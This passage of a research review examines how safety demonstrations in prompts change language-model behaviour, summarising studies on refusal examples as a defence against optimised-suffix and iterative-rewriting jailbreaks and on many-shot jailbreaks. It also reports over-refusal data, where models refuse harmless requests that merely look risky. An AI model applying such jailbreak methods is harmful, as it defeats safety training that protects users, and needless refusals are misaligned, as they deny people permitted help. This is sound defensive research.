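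The prompts with examples also had the written description, so the table doesn't show which of the two made the models safer. A prompt with the description and only one example, about renewable energy, brought the 70B model to 4.88, even though the example contains nothing harmful and no refusal. Plainly written examples without the description raised the 7B model only to 1.97. Most of the gain therefore came from the description, the style of the answers or both.

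Lin and colleagues argue that training a model to be an assistant mainly changes its style. They fed answers from the tuned Llama-2 7B to its base model, one token at a time. For 78% of the tokens, the base model's top prediction matched the answer. The largest differences came early in the answers and often involved words like "However", "sorry" and "cannot". But a refusal can depend on a single such word, so changing a few tokens can still have large consequences.

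Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that the method usually falls short of proper training. They used MT-Bench, which rates answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1 8B with the three examples scored 6.95 on the first question and 5.31 on the follow-up, while its tuned version scored 8.27 and 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Some of the original success came from the settings for choosing tokens. With those settings, the base model Mistral 7B scored 6.52 without examples and 6.99 with three.

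Zhao and colleagues then changed the three examples to see what the Mistral model took from them.

| Examples in the prompt | Score on the first question |
|---|---|
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 |
| Answers only | 6.94 |
| None | 6.52 |
| Questions only | 5.90 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 |
| Questions with answers from a different kind of task | 4.13 |

The answers alone worked nearly as well as the full examples, so the model seems to have learned mostly how an answer should look. With six examples, the correct pairs had a clearer advantage (7.43 against 7.02). Wrong pairs made the responses noticeably worse, unlike the random labels in Min and colleagues' study. However, Zhao and colleagues measured only helpfulness, and safety may depend on other features of the examples.

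### Refusals as a defence

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used refusals to protect tuned models from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. They put one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. In one kind of attack, the message ended with a string of text optimised on other models. In the other, a second model kept rewriting the request until it worked. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

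| Model | Optimised text: no, one, two refusals | Rewritten request: no, one, two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60%, 12%, 4% | 59%, 51%, 48% |
| Llama-2 7B | 21%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 16%, 2% |
| Qwen 7B | 35%, 22%, 21% | 43%, 14%, 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1%, 0%, 0% | 20%, 8%, 2% |

The refusals helped in every case, but by very different amounts. They helped less when the attacker optimised the text with the refusals already in the prompt. In that case, two refusals lowered the attack's average success rate for the three open models from 65% to 40%.

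Many developers also give a model written safety instructions, and adding examples to these can backfire. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined two kinds of instruction with three examples and tested the models against six kinds of jailbreak. The "role" instruction began "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and the "task" instruction began by describing the model's task. The examples were either refusals or ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France.

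They conclude that examples strengthen role instructions and weaken task instructions. But their average for role instructions leaves out a model that reasons before it answers, and the examples did badly on that model. Their average for task instructions includes it. The next table averages over the same five models throughout.

| Instruction | Change in safe answers with ordinary examples | Change in safe answers with refusals |
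|---|---|---|
| Role | +0.1 points (from −5.0 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (from −13.2 to +4.5) |
| Task | −6.6 points (from −21.2 to +4.7) | −8.7 points (from −15.9 to +0.1) |

On average, the examples made no difference to role instructions and weakened task instructions. Across the study's four datasets, the average changes were slightly negative for both and varied widely. Example refusals gave no better protection than facts about France, which is hard to explain if models simply repeat the kind of answer they have just seen.

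The refusal examples may have had little room to improve safety, since between 91% and 99% of answers were already safe with a role instruction alone. That explains a small benefit but not a drop in safety. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples draw attention away from the task instruction. But they tried only one wording of each instruction, and both wordings told the model to refuse harmful requests, so the difference between role and task instructions may not be the cause.

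### Needless refusals

A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a defence must also leave it able to answer harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found that adding demonstrations of refusal hardly changed scores on ordinary language tasks and MT-Bench, and they call the defence harmless. But those tests contain few requests that only look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon, which are the ones a model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

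Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested such requests on base models. They added two safety examples to the three from URIAL and wrote each safety example in three versions. One had only a refusal sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", another had only the reasons for refusing, and the third had both.

| Content of the two safety examples | Llama-3.1 8B: harmless requests answered | Llama-3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmless requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered |
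|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence | 58% | 1% | 52% | 1% |
| Reasons | 81% | 6% | 72% | 4% |
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 52% | 3% | 49% | 4% |

Leaving out the refusal sentence raised the share of harmless requests the models answered by at least 20 percentage points. Safety fell by at most five points on one set of harmful requests and did not clearly fall on a second set. These results show that the refusal sentence causes needless refusals. They do not show whether examples with reasons alone cause any, because Kim and Kim did not include a prompt without safety examples.

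The harmful request in each example could also have its own effect. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in retrieved documents can make models refuse harmless questions. A suitable control would present the same harmful requests without answers. Written rules have a similar side effect. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that detailed safety rules in the prompt made models safer but also led them to apply prohibitions where they didn't belong.

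In current commercial models, an earlier refusal can make a later one more or less likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on questions that asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Five models were significantly less likely to answer if they had first refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic. But the same earlier refusal raised Claude Opus 5's answer rate by 17 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11.

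In another condition, the model had first answered a neutral factual question about the same type of institution. This made all nine models less willing to answer, by 4 to 35 points, perhaps because a factual start makes an opinion seem out of place. Jordan used only one family of questions, and the two conditions also differ in topic, so they don't isolate the effect of a refusal. Still, the results count against a simple form of priming in which models repeat their last kind of response, whether it was a refusal or an answer.

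### A phrase, a style or a judgement

A model could pick up at least three things from a safe demonstration: an opening phrase, such as "I'm sorry", that it then continues from; a careful style, with warnings and alternatives; or a judgement about which requests are harmful. The table gives a control for each.

| What may carry over | Change to the demonstrations | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
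| An opening phrase | Keep the requests and reasons, and use no opening, one fixed opening or a new opening each time | The fixed opening causes the most needless refusals |
| A style of answer | Use only harmless requests, answered either plainly or carefully | Harmful requests get safer answers after the careful style |
| A judgement | Mix refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests that contain the same risky words | The model refuses new harmful requests and answers new harmless ones |

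Kim and Kim ran a test close to the control for opening phrases, but they trained Llama-3.1 8B on the examples instead of putting them in a prompt. After training on safety examples that gave only reasons, the model answered 65% of the harmless requests that look harmful. When every safety example also began with the same refusal sentence, it answered 40%. With fifteen different refusal sentences, it answered 55%. When "Thank you for asking!" came before the reasons instead, it answered 45%. That phrase doesn't refuse anything, so much of the drop must come from the model learning to connect a fixed opening with risky-looking requests.

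The evidence on style comes mainly from the renewable energy example, which Lin and colleagues combined with a written description. Repeating the test with only the description would show whether the style added any safety.

Kim and Kim offer a hint about judgement, again from training. A model trained on reasons that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, answered 75% of the harmless requests, compared with 63% for one trained on vaguer reasons about "this kind of behavior". Naming the danger may help a model learn what made the request harmful.

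Even the mixed demonstrations in the table can't show that a model has learned a new judgement, because a tuned model can already roughly identify harmful requests, and the demonstrations may only activate that ability. An arbitrary rule would be a better test. The demonstrations could show refusals of questions about ferries and answers to questions about trains, in the same style and with varied openings. If the model then refused to explain how to cross from Holyhead to Dublin by sea, it would have learned the rule from the prompt and not just a phrase or the word "ferry".

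### Shared words, number and distance

If the lexical boost has a counterpart in refusals, a refusal should affect later requests more when they share its risky word. Kim and Kim found this pattern in training. When they added the refusal sentence only to examples whose request contained "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. Harmless requests containing "kill", "drug" or "steal" were unaffected, but the share answered for "money" fell from 60% to 42%, so the effect was not always confined to one word. To test this in a prompt, researchers could place a refusal about killing a person before a question about killing a computer process, then increase the distance between them.

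The effect of each example doesn't decline steadily as more are added. When Vicuna was attacked with the optimised text, the first refusal cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of about 3. When Llama-2 was attacked with the rewritten requests, the first refusal cut the odds by a factor of less than 2 and the second by a factor of about 9.

Refusals near the start of a prompt also compete with whatever follows. Wei and colleagues placed two refusals before an attacker's harmful examples. With one harmful example, the attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 8% to 1%, but with ten it fell only from 87% to 56%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one short refusal at the end of the prompt instead. Kaschak's experiments with people give some support to this placement, since one recent prime with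 a repeated verb outweighed ten older ones.

### Why a safe model should change less

A safe example should change an already safe model less than it changes a base model, because the safe model has little room to improve. Suppose one example divides the odds of a harmful answer by three. A base model that answers harmfully half the time would drop to 25%, but a tuned model that does so 1% of the time would drop only to about 0.3%. If the prediction about rarity is right, the tuned model's odds should also change less. A base model has even more to gain because the examples also establish that it is writing an assistant's replies.

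Wei and colleagues offer a proof that treats a model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe writer, with each example shifting the odds between the two by at least a fixed factor. A single safe example is no more powerful than a harmful one in this proof, but fewer safe examples can be enough because the model starts closer to the safe writer. If the harmful writer has a weight of 1% and the factor is 2.7, then by their formula, four safe examples are enough to bring the model within 0.05 of the safe writer on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Coming equally close to the harmful writer takes nine harmful examples. But a model with a harmful weight of 1% is already within 0.05 of the safe writer with no examples.

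The experiments above don't measure the difference between base and tuned models directly. Lin and colleagues gave their examples only to base models, as did Kim and Kim, while Wei and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested only tuned ones. Comparisons between tuned models don't clearly support the prediction that rarer answers have a larger effect. Against rewritten requests, one example of a refusal divided the odds of a successful attack by 2.9 in GPT-4, where 20% of attacks had worked without it, but by only 1.4 in Vicuna, where 59% had. A safe answer should have been more surprising to Vicuna, yet the refusal changed its behaviour less, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

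A direct test would give the same safe examples to a base model and its tuned version, using requests that each model answers harmfully about 30% of the time. The baseline prompts should contain the same number of ordinary examples, so that the base model is already writing as an assistant. If surprise matters, the odds of a harmful answer should change by a similar amount in both models when the safe answers are equally improbable under each, and by more in the base model when they are less probable under it.
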